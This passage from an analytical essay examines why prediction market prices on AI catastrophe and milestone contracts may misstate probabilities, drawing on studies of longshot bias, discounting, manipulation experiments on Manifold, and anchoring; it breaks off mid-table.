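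*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests why anybody would buy Yes shares in a market on Christ's return. Traders who hold No shares may need cash later in the year for better bets, and they can get it only by selling those shares. That raises the Yes price, and Yes buyers could then sell at a profit. Something similar happened with longshots in the 2024 US election. Yes shares in a Kamala Harris win in Kentucky traded at 0.3% in late October and about 1.5% on election day, although the post's author put the real chance at 0.1%. Traders who bought in October and sold on election day received five times what they had paid, even though nobody thought Harris's chances had improved.

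Commenters on the post offered other explanations, including joke bets, Polymarket's rewards for posting offers, and the risk that the contract would resolve wrongly. Any of these can keep a price a few percentage points above zero, which could be the entire price of an AI catastrophe contract trading at 3%.

### Page and Clemen's evidence from Intrade

Page and Clemen's model also predicts where in the range a price will settle when traders disagree. Suppose ten traders have equal amounts of money. Nine put the chance at 2% and one at 30%. If the contract resolved tomorrow, the price would be 10%, since a tenth of the money would be on Yes. If it resolves in five years and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the nine won't buy No until Yes reaches 19.5%, while the tenth will buy Yes at up to 24.7%. The price settles at about 19.5%, nearly twice as high, because only the tenth trader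 is willing to tie up money in the contract at lower prices.

For likely events, the reverse happens. Yes shares cost more than No shares, so their buyers drop out and the price falls. Long waits should therefore push prices towards 50% if traders' beliefs cluster around a single peak. Page and Clemen simulated markets with 10,000 traders and got this result both for traders who ignored risk and for cautious traders with logarithmic utility.

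Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most. Many were linked, such as those on rival candidates for the same office, so Page and Clemen sorted the markets into 597 groups and drew ten transactions at random from each group. This kept markets on the US presidency from dominating the sample.

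Contracts priced at 20% paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80% paid out 87.4% of the time. The gaps were larger in political markets, where the payout rates at those prices were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias toward 50% was stronger among prices recorded more than 100 days before expiry, and it grew with time to expiry in a separate statistical model. The model's rounded coefficients imply that a 20% price meant about an 18% chance just before expiry and about 12% with 200 days left, give or take three points for the rounding.

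The data fit the discounting explanation only in part. Page and Clemen used the first half of their markets to devise a rule, which was to buy contracts priced above 50% and sell those priced below. The rule earned an average of 9.55% in the second half. Traders would need a discount rate of about 25% a year to make that profit unattractive, which is far above ordinary interest. Page and Clemen suggest that gamblers dislike tying up money they could otherwise bet, and that the best traders could earn more by moving from bet to bet. The bias appeared on Intrade even though it paid interest on balances over $20,000. People also know less about distant events, which might produce a similar pattern without any discounting.

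The model fails near 0 and 100%. At 5% interest, nobody who trades for profit should buy the likelier side of a one-year contract priced below 5% or above 95%. Intrade users did, and prices at the extremes were close to how often the events happened. Page and Clemen suspect that the people still trading there enjoy gambling or want to send a message through the price. The same applies to a five-year AI contract that trades at 2%. Someone who buys No at 98 cents can make at most 2 cents in five years, so profit can't be the motive unless they expect to sell early or the platform pays interest.

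### Later studies

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each group of trades, Le estimated a slope relating the log-odds of the price to the log-odds of the event. A slope of 1 means good calibration, and a higher slope means prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead. At a slope of 1.32, and with no other bias, a 20% price means about a 14% chance. More than a month ahead, the slope was 1.73 for politics and 1.74 for sports, while entertainment, at 0.96, showed no such bias. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also reports that calibration in sports markets changes with time to expiry.

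Le's study replicates the pattern but does not show that lost interest causes it. Political prices were too close to 50% even in the last hour, when traders had almost no interest to lose. The overpriced longshots that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi were also within ten days of closing. Le left out prices below 5%, where most catastrophe contracts would sit, and did not analyse AI contracts as a category.

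In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tried to isolate the effect of waiting by simulating markets with AI traders. Each of the 400 sessions had ten traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The true probability was either 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw 200 random draws from it, enough for a decent estimate. The event resolved in either four days or two years, and traders could earn 4% safely or about 10% with risk on money they kept out of the market.

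Lengthening the wait for markets to resolve raised the average price error from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points. Maresca's extension of an earlier theoretical model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Participation fell much more sharply, with the share of traders' wealth in the market dropping from 75% to 17%. When the market paid 4% interest on positions, roughly what some platforms now pay, that share recovered to 62% and most of the extra error disappeared.

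Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. That seems right for markets that start with ten well-informed traders and an empty order book. Page and Clemen's formula gives a range of 4.6 to 12.2% for a true probability of 5% and a two-year wait, and these traders began close to the right answer, so there was little to correct. The simulation didn't test markets that open at 50%, where somebody has to pay to bring the price down. AI traders may also tolerate waiting better than people do.

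### When the winners can't collect

Interest on positions can't help someone who bets on human extinction and wins. *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* points out that a person who expects the world to end would do better to spend the money beforehand. A bet in dollars that the dollar will become worthless has the same problem. Bettors can easily avoid it there by betting in something else, but no currency is worth having after extinction.

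The distortion is a matter of degree. Let *k* be the value of a dollar to a trader if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Leaving aside the wait, a trader who puts the probability at *q* is indifferent between Yes and No at a price of

$$p = \frac{qk}{qk + 1 - q}$$

If *q* is 20% and *k* is 1, the price is 20%, which matches the probability. The price falls to 11% if the event would make money half as useful, and to 2.4% if it would make money a tenth as useful. At *k* = 0, the price is zero for anyone who isn't certain of extinction. The price can also be too high. Someone who would lose their job to AI might value a dollar twice as much afterwards, and would pay 33% for a contract on an event with a 20% chance, as insurance.

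Ordinary AI milestones may be affected too. The forum post describes a hypothetical market on whether AI lawyers will represent most people by 2035. Traders who think AI this capable would soon bring the end of money, or of humanity, would have no use for a Yes payout, so they would bet on slow progress even if they expected fast progress. The post leaves open whether any such distortion has occurred, and many people who trade for fun have probably never thought about *k*.

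A self-interested trader thus has no reason to buy Yes on extinction and hold it to the end. The trader can profit only by selling to somebody else at a higher price, perhaps after an alarming news story, and the last buyer loses the money. A trader who buys No gives up the interest the money could have earned in a savings account. Both the No payout and the savings are useful only if humanity survives, so the trader can compare them assuming that it does. With five years to go, buying No beats saving at 4% only if Yes is priced above 17.8%, whether the trader thinks extinction has a 1% chance or a 50% chance. For extinction by 2100, Yes would have to be above about 94%. Trades made on this reasoning don't reflect anyone's estimate of the risk.

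### What a Manifold price on extinction reflects

Manifold nevertheless has markets on AI extinction with prices well above zero. Its traders bet mana, which earns no interest and has no purchasing power to lose in a catastrophe. Some probably treat a bet as a public statement, and buy Yes at 10% because they believe the risk is higher and want others to see a higher price. They expect to lose the mana if humanity survives and to collect nothing if it doesn't.

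Sincere bets of this kind make the market into a poll in which rich accounts get more votes. They also let a user hold a price up with relatively little mana. If a user posts a standing offer to spend 100,000 mana on Yes at 15%, anyone who wants to push the price below 15% must first fill that offer by buying about 667,000 No shares at 0.85 mana each. That takes 567,000 mana, the combined starting balances of 567 new users. The No buyers would eventually get a good return if they are right, but their mana could be stuck for decades. Critics of Manifold have accused a few wealthy users of fixing extinction prices this way. Holding a price down at 15% is harder, because the user must put up nearly six times as much mana as the Yes buyers.

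Manifold's prices are not far from the results of surveys of AI experts, and defenders argue that the bias therefore can't be very large. The agreement does count against the claim that the prices are arbitrary, since it would be a coincidence if a couple of rich eccentrics were choosing the numbers. But Manifold users read those surveys, and a trader with no hope of profit could easily adopt the published figure, in which case the price would add no information to the survey. Better evidence would be a market whose price moved months before survey answers followed, or one that stayed accurate on related questions that do resolve.

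### Attempts to make such bets worth placing

Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, proposes that market operators invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns suited to each trader's attitude to risk. This would make up for most of the interest they lose. If the portfolio holds shares, a bet on AI also becomes a bet on AI's effect on the stock market. If an AI milestone doubled share prices, Yes would pay out in shares worth twice as much, and its price would overstate the probability, as it does for the worker who wants insurance. Government bills avoid most of that problem but earn a lower return, and neither investment makes extinction easier to price.

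In an up-front bet, someone who doubts that humanity will go extinct pays a worrier $100 now, and the worrier pays back a larger sum in five years if humanity is still here. This lets the worrier spend the money before any extinction happens. At 4% annual interest, someone who sees no risk would agree to pay back up to $122. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within five years at 2% would agree to pay back up to $124, and someone who puts it at 30% would agree to up to $174.

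But this bet is an unsecured loan. A doubter who sees a 2% chance that the worrier will fail to pay also wants $124, so the terms can't distinguish a small risk of extinction from a small risk of default. Collateral would reassure the doubter, but it would lock up the money the worrier was supposed to spend. The worrier could also borrow from a bank, which won't collect after extinction either, so the worrier would take the bet only if it offered better terms. Up-front bets can therefore show that someone is seriously alarmed, but they are nearly useless for distinguishing a 1% estimate of extinction risk from a 3% estimate.

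Another option is to bet on a proxy, an earlier and smaller event after which people would still want money. For example, traders might bet on whether an AI system will cause at least 100 deaths by 2028. Such questions resolve soon, and researchers can check calibration once enough of them have. It is harder to infer the risk of catastrophe from the proxy's price. Suppose the market price implies a 20% chance of the proxy event, and a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is 5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 1.4%. If the forecaster changes the 5% to 30%, the overall risk becomes 6.4%, although the market price hasn't moved. The estimate depends mostly on conditional probabilities that no market has tested. The proxy event might even lower the risk by prompting governments to act, and the worst kind of catastrophe might come without any such warning.

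Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2023 for questions that nobody will ever be able to answer. Forecasters earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, so the organisers can pay them within weeks. If the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one.

However, forecasters can also score well by all picking the same obvious number. Suppose one has good evidence that a risk is 15% but expects the others to answer 4% because a well-known survey reported that figure. That forecaster can expect a better score by answering 4%, so the evidence stays private. Any figure that forecasters can already see, including a market's default starting price, could serve as the obvious number. Dividing forecasters into separate groups and letting them exchange arguments within each group should help, but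 not if they have all read the same survey.

Traders can create something similar with a short-term contract on the future price of a long-term one. The short-term contract resolves quickly regardless of the underlying question, but it also gives people a reason to manipulate the long-term contract's price. Polymarket, for example, had a side market on whether the Yes price of its contract on Christ's return in 2026 would rise above 5%. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket*, citing the lawyer Ted Frank, attributes a subsequent rise in the Yes price to the side market.

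## Experiments on anchoring and price shocks

In theory, a carelessly set price can last because correcting it earns too little or because traders mistake it for evidence. Measuring how long such a price lasts on a real platform requires making prices wrong on purpose and watching what other traders do. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) did this in 817 yes/no markets on Manifold for *How manipulable are prediction markets?* AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets.

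### Random pushes in 817 markets

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group, they bought Yes shares until the price rose five percentage points. In the second, they bought No shares until it fell five points, and they left the third alone as a control. They bet only once in each market, then recorded its price every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

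A single market's later price shows little about the effect of a bet, because news moves the price too. Across hundreds of randomly assigned markets, news should raise the Yes group about as much as the No group, so a lasting gap between the two averages must come from the bets. The bets opened a gap of 10 points. Other traders closed a quarter of it in the first week and closed much less of it after that.

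| Time since the bets | Gap between Yes and No groups | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.9 points | 3.6 to 8.1 |

The last row leaves out 46 markets that had already resolved, since their prices generally end near 0 or 100% regardless of what anyone did earlier. With those included, the gap is 5.6 points. The intervals widen over time because news accumulates, so the data can't show whether the gap really shrank between day 30 and day 60.

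After a week, the Yes group was 4.4 points above the control group and the No group was 3.1 points below it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. It is consistent with the market-maker arithmetic, which makes prices harder to correct downwards than upwards, but that asymmetry is strongest near zero and few of these markets were priced there.

Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where moving the price five points would have cost more than 200 mana, which a user could at the time convert into a $2 donation to charity. Trades worth $2 or less therefore caused errors of several points that were still visible two months later.

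Errors of this size barely show up in accuracy statistics. Shifting a well-calibrated price by four points worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04², or 0.0016. Manifold can therefore have a good overall record, as Rasooly and Rozzi say it does, while many of its prices are a few points off for no good reason. Few people would care about a four-point error on an election at 50%, but the same error can double the estimated chance of an AI disaster from 4% to 8%.

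### Which markets recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi also split the markets by five features and compared the gaps after one week. They divided the sample at the median for number of traders, number of comments and total volume.

| Feature | Gap where it was present or high | Gap where it was absent or low | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.04 |
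| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.10 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.07 |
| Total volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the same direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence of a difference is weakest for total volume. The features tend to occur together in popular markets, and nobody assigned them at random, so the table doesn't show which of them speeds up a correction.

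Having more traders helped, but the gap was not limited to tiny markets. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), it was still 6.3 points after a week.

### The AI markets outside the experiment

Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and markets that would resolve after 2025, so the thinnest and most distant AI markets were not in their sample. They thought very long-run markets might be relatively easy to manipulate, but left them out as unrepresentative of other platforms. They also excluded markets in their first week, when a default starting price matters most.

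Catastrophe markets priced at 5% or less could not qualify, because their prices can't fall by five points. Even at 6%, under the constant-product rule, lowering the price to 1% takes nearly 60 times as much money as raising it from 50% to 55% in a pool of the same size. The 200-mana limit would have removed nearly all catastrophe markets at such prices.

The same limit removed the deepest markets. At a price of 50%, it excluded pools with more than about 1,900 shares of each kind. The experiment therefore covers mid-sized Manifold markets, which on average had 27 traders and had seen 25 mana of trading in the previous day.

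If the trend by number of traders continues below ten, smaller markets would keep even more of a push to their prices, but that is an extrapolation. The published results also pool all topics, so AI markets may have recovered faster or slower than the rest. The replication data give each market's topic, so a researcher could estimate the one-week gap for the 103 AI markets to within about 2.5 points, assuming their prices are about as volatile as the others.

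### A version with money

Manifold briefly ran markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem for about a dollar a unit, minus a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment in 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. Their first results were already circulating, and they worried that a string of five-point bets would look suspicious, so they pushed prices by four points instead. This time they used a Yes group and a No group but no control group. They also set no minimum number of traders, and at least one market had only one. The average push cost $15.72.

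The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. The confidence interval at six days runs from about 1.8 to 7.5 points, so the pushes clearly still had an effect, but its size is uncertain. Manifold suspended trading in most of these markets before the last of them had run for a week.

Overall, traders corrected prices faster in Sweepcash markets, where they could withdraw their winnings, than in mana markets, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the day before the push, traders removed 43% of the gap in Sweepcash markets and 51% in mana markets. There is no sign in these figures that redeemable money by itself speeds up corrections, although with 110 markets the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

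### Why the correction stopped

Rasooly and Rozzi offer two explanations. The first is that traders correct prices too little because they are cautious and have limited money. If it costs the full 200 mana to push a market from 50% to 55%, a trader who knows that 50% is right can restore the price by spending 181 mana on No shares. The expected profit is about 9.5 mana, worth ten cents when donated to charity, with an even chance of losing all 181. Most people would reasonably buy only a few shares or none.

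In the basic version of their simulations, eleven such traders have 100 mana each, their beliefs range evenly from 0 to 100%, and the market maker's pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind. After an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, the traders bring it back to about 53%, where it stays. With 61 traders, it returns to about 51%. Agreement helps only a little, since eleven traders who all believe the probability is exactly 50% still remove only about half of the push.

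The second explanation is that traders learn from the price. Somebody who sees a market rise from 50% to 55% may suspect that the buyer knew something and raise their estimate. In the simulations, traders replace their beliefs with a weighted average of their original belief and the current price. With a 20% weight on the price, traders remove 37% of the push, compared with 40% when they ignore the price. At a weight of 80% they remove 16%, and at 100% they remove nothing, because every trader's belief then equals the manipulated price.

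The Metaculus comparison gives some support to the learning explanation. Traders who can look up another estimate have less need to rely on the Manifold price, and traders removed 47% of the gap in markets with a matching Metaculus question, compared with 23% in the others. But only 9% of the markets had a match, and questions that appear on both sites probably attract more attention.

A third possibility is that many markets had nobody watching them. If traders arrived at a steady rate and removed a quarter of the remaining gap each week, only 2.9 points would be left after 30 days. The actual gap was 6.9 points, so the correction slowed considerably. Rasooly and Rozzi expected this slowdown because the price in their model approaches a level short of its old one. However, a mixture of busy markets that recover within days and dormant ones that never recover would produce the same average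 curve. The averages therefore can't show whether a typical price had settled at the wrong level or was still uncorrected because no trader had visited the market.

How much traders learn from a price should also depend on whether they trust it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied a related problem in a laboratory experiment where managers could use market prices to choose a policy. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information in prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse choices even when no manipulation occurred. Distrust might make a false price less persuasive to other traders, but people who distrust every thin market also ignore what its traders know.

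### Prices that recovered within a day

Several earlier tests found much faster corrections. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, describe an experiment one of them ran on the University of Iowa's market for the 2000 US presidential election. The market had two kinds of contract, one paying out on the winner of the popular vote and the other according to the candidates' vote shares. The experimenter made 11 rounds of trades about ten days apart, four of them in both contracts at once, and used a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to favour. The trades came to $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume.

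The experimenter traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false signal was hardest to check, but other traders still reversed half of the average price change within two hours and all of it within about twelve. When the experimenter moved both contracts together, as somebody with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day. When the experimenter moved only one contract, the other barely changed, which suggests that traders did not treat the purchases as news. With only 11 rounds, Rhode and Strumpf could have missed a small effect that lasted longer.

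They also examined two apparent attacks on TradeSports, a real-money exchange, during the 2004 election campaign. On 15 October, one investor's sales cut the price of a George W. Bush victory from 54 to 10 in about three minutes, at a cost of roughly $20,000. In September, the price had fallen 13 points in 14 minutes. Both times the price recovered within an hour. These were not experiments, and the sellers' motives remain unknown.

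The Manifold market on a felony charge against Austin Chen also recovered quickly. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, says in *Mantic Monday* that he pushed the price with Chen's permission and that the correction took 40 minutes. He called this a pretty good sign, but warned that a real attacker might make several small bets and try to move the price by only a few points. Rasooly and Rozzi later tried something similar, although they made only one bet per market.

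At a racetrack, the odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on randomly chosen horses, then cancelled the bets before the race. The bets had a net effect close to zero on other people's betting, compared with similar horses that he left alone. The result was the same for $1,000 bets at a smaller track as for $500 bets at a large one.

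Camerer withdrew the money himself, after about 12 minutes according to Rasooly and Rozzi, so nobody else had to bet to correct the odds. His experiment therefore tests whether bettors learn from other people's bets, but not whether they trade to correct distorted odds. Camerer concluded that some bettors inferred information from his bets while others reacted in the opposite way, and that the two roughly cancelled out on average.

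| Test | Initial price change | Trading beforehand | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasooly and Rozzi, mana | 5 points | 25 mana a day | 75% after a week |
| Rasooly and Rozzi, Sweepcash | 4 points | About $21 a day | 58% after six days |
| Rhode and Strumpf, contract on the winner | About 2.5 points | $870 a day | About zero after five hours |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | 44 points | $32 a minute | About zero within an hour |
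| *Mantic Monday* | 91 points | Not reported | Zero after 40 minutes |

### What could explain the difference

The size of a price shock may explain how quickly traders reverse it, because the reward for correcting a price grows roughly with the square of the error. If Alexander's market followed the constant-product rule from a 50% start and no user had a standing offer in it, a single trader who returned the price from 95% to 4% would have spent about 225 mana and expected to gain about 183. Undoing a push from 50% to 55% in the same pool would bring an expected gain of only 0.24 mana. The TradeSports attacks also fit this explanation, since the 44-point fall became statistically undetectable within three minutes of its end, while the 13-point fall took about 45 minutes.

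But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Iowa pushes were smaller than those on Manifold and disappeared anyway. Iowa had far more traffic, with about a thousand people trading in its presidential markets and more trades in the winner's contract in a day than most of the Manifold markets had ever had. The Manifold results, when split by recent trading, also suggest that traffic matters.

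Iowa's quieter contract, on vote shares, is weak evidence that a market with little trading can still recover from a price shock. It traded only $66 a day, and a typical push was nearly twice that. After a push, the price stayed almost unchanged for nine hours and then quickly went back. The evidence is weak because the initial effect was less than 1% of the price. Traders could also check the price against the busier contract and the opinion polls. An AI contract on Manifold may have a matching contract on Metaculus or Polymarket, but there is no poll for the chance that an AI system causes a disaster.

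Repetition could help prices recover in two ways. People who have seen thousands of similar events may agree on what a price should be, or traders may learn to recognise a manipulator who keeps coming back. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest the first explanation for Camerer's racetracks, and in their simulations prices recover further when traders agree. That would be a problem for AI risk markets, where the events are new and people have long disagreed about them. The Iowa results go against the second explanation, because prices recovered within two and a half hours in the first half of the experiment but took about a day in the second half. The later pushes also had larger initial effects, and Rhode and Strumpf suspect that people who joined shortly before the election were less experienced.

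They also noticed that prices recovered faster in more recent markets. In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, prices took days to recover from episodes that newspapers blamed on manipulation, compared with hours on the Iowa Electronic Markets and minutes on TradeSports. Prices on Manifold recovered much more slowly than this trend would suggest. Better technology evidently doesn't guarantee fast corrections when people spread their attention across thousands of small markets.

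How quickly a price recovers may also depend on the trading system. Iowa and TradeSports used order books, which match traders with each other. On an order book, a trader can help restore the old price just by posting an offer, whereas an automated market maker's price moves only when somebody trades. A thin AI contract on Polymarket, which uses an order book, might therefore recover faster than one with the same traders on Manifold, which uses an automated market maker. None of these experiments compared the two systems with everything else held equal.

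Rasooly and Rozzi conjecture that a price shock of a given size would last longer in high-value markets, because reversing it costs more and because an expensive bet looks better informed, but they didn't have the budget to test this. If they are right, more visitors would speed up the correction, while more money behind the price would slow it down.

All the randomised trades probably understate how much a determined trader could distort prices. Rasooly and Rozzi bet once and left, whereas a manipulator can bet again whenever the price recovers. A trader can also distort prices without meaning to deceive anybody, because prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015).

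### From pushes to starting prices

A push in an established market differs slightly from a careless starting price, because traders have already had at least a week to correct the starting price. In the theory, however, if an outsider buys Yes shares from an LMSR market maker and never sells them, cautious traders with exponential utility and fixed beliefs end up at the same price as if the market had opened higher. The share of the push that remains in the final price, measured in log-odds, equals the weight of the starting price in the final price. With *b* = 100 and ten traders who each have a risk tolerance of 10, that share is one half.

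Suppose the 59% of the gap that remained after 60 days was permanent and reflected this weight alone. A market that opened at 50% would then settle at about 17% if every trader believed the probability was 2%. This is only an illustration, because Manifold doesn't use LMSR, some of the persistence probably came from learning or neglect, and Alexander's push suggests that traders correct glaring errors much more thoroughly than small ones.

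People may also read a default differently from a bet. A five-point rise could mean that somebody knows something, but experienced users know that 50% on a new market often means nothing. In May 2023, a Manifold market asked whether a major statement on AI risk would appear before the end of the month. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* reports that the market opened at 50% and traders quickly bid it down to 10%, although they had no particular evidence. Only one user bought Yes on the first day. He worked on AI, but the others knew him mainly as a keen trader and didn't assume that he had inside information. The statement did appear that month, so a quick move away from the default doesn't necessarily make a price more accurate.

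That market resolved within days, and its default starting price looked far too high. Traders have less reason to hurry when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040, and some may find 50% plausible.

### Anchors that no formula imposes

Anchoring occurs when a displayed number pulls people's own estimates toward it, and it can occur even when the number has no effect on what anyone pays. Before betting starts at a racetrack, for example, the track publishes its own predicted odds for each horse, called the morning line. The actual odds depend only on the bets, so the morning line does not directly affect them.

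*The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) reports that the morning line predicts the betting odds until minutes before the race, even though it overstates longshots' chances and understates favourites'. A morning line of 30/1 implies that a horse will win about 3% of the time, but such horses win about 1%. Horses at 1/1 win nearly two thirds of the time instead of the implied half. In the last few minutes, the betting odds lengthen for longshots and shorten for favourites, which removes some of the error.

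One would expect this pattern if early bettors copied the morning line and better-informed people bet late. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) argues that longshots become too expensive even if only some bettors believe the track's numbers. But the tracks did not choose their numbers at random. The people who set the morning line say they are trying to predict how the public will bet, so they might just be good at predicting the public's mistakes. The early odds would then match the morning line even if no bettor had read it.

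If bettors do copy it, the late correction is less reassuring for AI markets than it looks. Bettors waiting for the best odds on a race must bet before its known start time, while traders in a contract that resolves in 2035 face no such deadline for years.

The list of possible answers can also act as an anchor. In 2013, Sonnemann and colleagues reported evidence from laboratory and field markets that prices lean towards equal shares across the listed answers. Suppose, for illustration, that prices end up a tenth of the way from traders' considered estimates to an equal share. An AI disaster that traders would otherwise put at 4% would trade at 8.6% as one of two answers, but at 4.6% as one of ten. Splitting "before 2030" into separate years would likewise raise its total price, though the question had not changed.

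On Manifold, this bias and the default of equal starting prices would both push the answers towards equal prices, while on an order book such a push would have to come from the traders. Somebody could separate the two effects on Manifold by listing the same answers in two markets, opening one at equal prices and the other at a considered estimate, and checking whether the prices converge.

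## Whether unlikely outcomes are overpriced

The cost of lowering a small price, the wait for a payout and the pull towards equal shares should all make contracts on unlikely events too expensive. Resolved contracts provide a direct test, because buyers of correctly priced contracts break even on average before fees. On Kalshi, buyers of cheap contracts lost most of their money. On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the result depend on the averaging method.

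### Losses on cheap Kalshi contracts

Bürgi and colleagues recorded the last price of each of their 46,282 Kalshi contracts and, where they could, its price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both sides of each trade gave them 313,972 prices. People who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Those who paid more than 50 cents made small gains.

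These percentages sound worse than the errors in probability behind them. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses its buyers 40%, although its price is only two points too high. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the profit on Yes contracts before fees, in cents:

$$\text{profit} = -1.736 + 0.034 \times \text{price}$$

At a price of 3 cents, the line gives an average loss of about 1.6 cents, so such contracts pay out about 1.4% of the time. A straight line is a rough guide so close to zero, but it suggests that the true chance was less than half what the price implied.

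The average return across all the contracts was about −20% before fees, even though traders only pass money among themselves. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, explain that the average gives cheap and expensive contracts equal weight. Suppose one trader pays 5 cents for Yes, another pays 95 cents for No, and the event has a 3% chance. The Yes buyer expects to lose 2 cents, or 40%, and the No buyer expects to gain the same 2 cents, or 2.1%. Their returns average −19%, although the expected gain and loss cancel out.

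Part of the loss comes from accepting existing offers instead of posting an offer and waiting. Traders who accepted offers lost 31.5% on average, while those who posted them lost 9.6%. At the time, Kalshi charged a fee only to traders who accepted offers, and on a 5-cent contract it was nearly 7% of the price. The bid–ask spread also costs proportionally more at low prices. If an event has a 3% chance, the bid is 2 cents and the ask is 4 cents, the midpoint is exactly right, but a buyer who accepts the ask still loses 25% on average. However, people who posted offers for contracts at 10 cents or less also lost money, so fees and spreads can't explain all of the loss.

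The sample leaves out the contracts with the lowest volumes and widest spreads, and markets open for less than a day, so it can't show how large the bias is for any of these. It also covers only the last ten days before closing, which may be a tiny part of an AI contract's life.

### Three averages from the same Polymarket trades

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For contracts that had resolved, they compared the price of each purchase with the final payout, assuming every buyer held to the end. They averaged the returns in three ways, one of which uses "parent events", their term for the headings under which Polymarket groups related contracts, such as one contract for each candidate in an election.

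| Weighting | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All money pooled | −19.3% | −47.0 to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4 to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each parent event equally | +4.1% | +1.3 to +6.9% | +0.39% |

Unlikely outcomes can be underpriced in events with a single contract and overpriced in events with many answers. As an invented example, suppose 100 events each have one contract trading at 5 cents, and six of those contracts pay out $1. Buying one share of each contract costs $5 and returns $6, a gain of 20%. Suppose another 20 events each have one favourite and ten unlikely answers trading at 5 cents each. If an unlikely answer wins in six of these events, buying one share of all 200 unlikely answers costs $10 and returns $6, a loss of 40%.

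Three correct calculations give different returns for the same contracts because they weight them differently. Weighting every contract equally gives a loss of 20%, because the 300 contracts cost $15 and return $12. Weighting every event equally gives a gain of 10%, the average of 100 gains of 20% and 20 losses of 40%. Pooling the money gives a loss of 37% if traders bought ten shares of each answer in the large events but only one share in the small ones, because they would have spent $105 and received $66.

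In the real data, contracts in events with 26 or more contracts lost 34%, which pulled down the average that weights every contract equally. Standalone contracts lost 2% and those in events with two to five contracts gained 40%, so returns don't fall steadily as the number of contracts in an event rises. The pooled loss depends heavily on a few large events, and leaving out the ten largest of roughly 250,000 events reduces it from 19.3% to 10.6%.

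The 6.3% loss has a narrow confidence interval but depends on which markets are included. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before their data ended, it became a 31% gain. Contracts at 90 cents or more showed small gains under all three weightings, so the evidence that favourites were too cheap is more consistent than the evidence that longshots were too expensive.

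The pooled figure measures what a typical dollar spent on longshots earned. The average that counts contracts equally is more relevant to a reader looking at one listed contract, though it counts an event with 50 related contracts 50 times.

Returns can also mislead a reader who cares about probabilities. With contracts counted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3%, yet paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This can happen because a small pricing error at 1 cent produces a large percentage loss. Suppose one group of contracts costs 1 cent and never pays, and an equally large group costs 8 cents and pays 10% of the time. The average return is −37.5%, even though the average price is half a percentage point too low.

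The largest errors, in percentage points, were in the middle of the price range. Contracts priced from 35 to 40 cents were nearly six points too expensive, and those from 60 to 65 cents were about seven points too cheap. Below 10 cents, the error never exceeded about half a point in any one-cent band. The bias may therefore be several points for an AI milestone trading at 37%. For a catastrophe trading at 3%, an error of half a point would be a sixth of the price.

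On Polymarket too, buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost much more when they accepted a seller's offer (31%) than when they posted their own bids (3.5%), counting each contract equally. Polymarket usually displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so the percentage on its website is probably less inflated than the price a buyer pays when accepting an offer.

### Technology contracts and contracts about one company

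The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, where longshots lost money and favourites gained under both the pooled and the equal-contract weighting. Sports contracts, more than half of all those that had resolved, did not show it. Many AI contracts belong to the Tech category, which had these results:

| Tech contracts | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
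|---|---|---|---|
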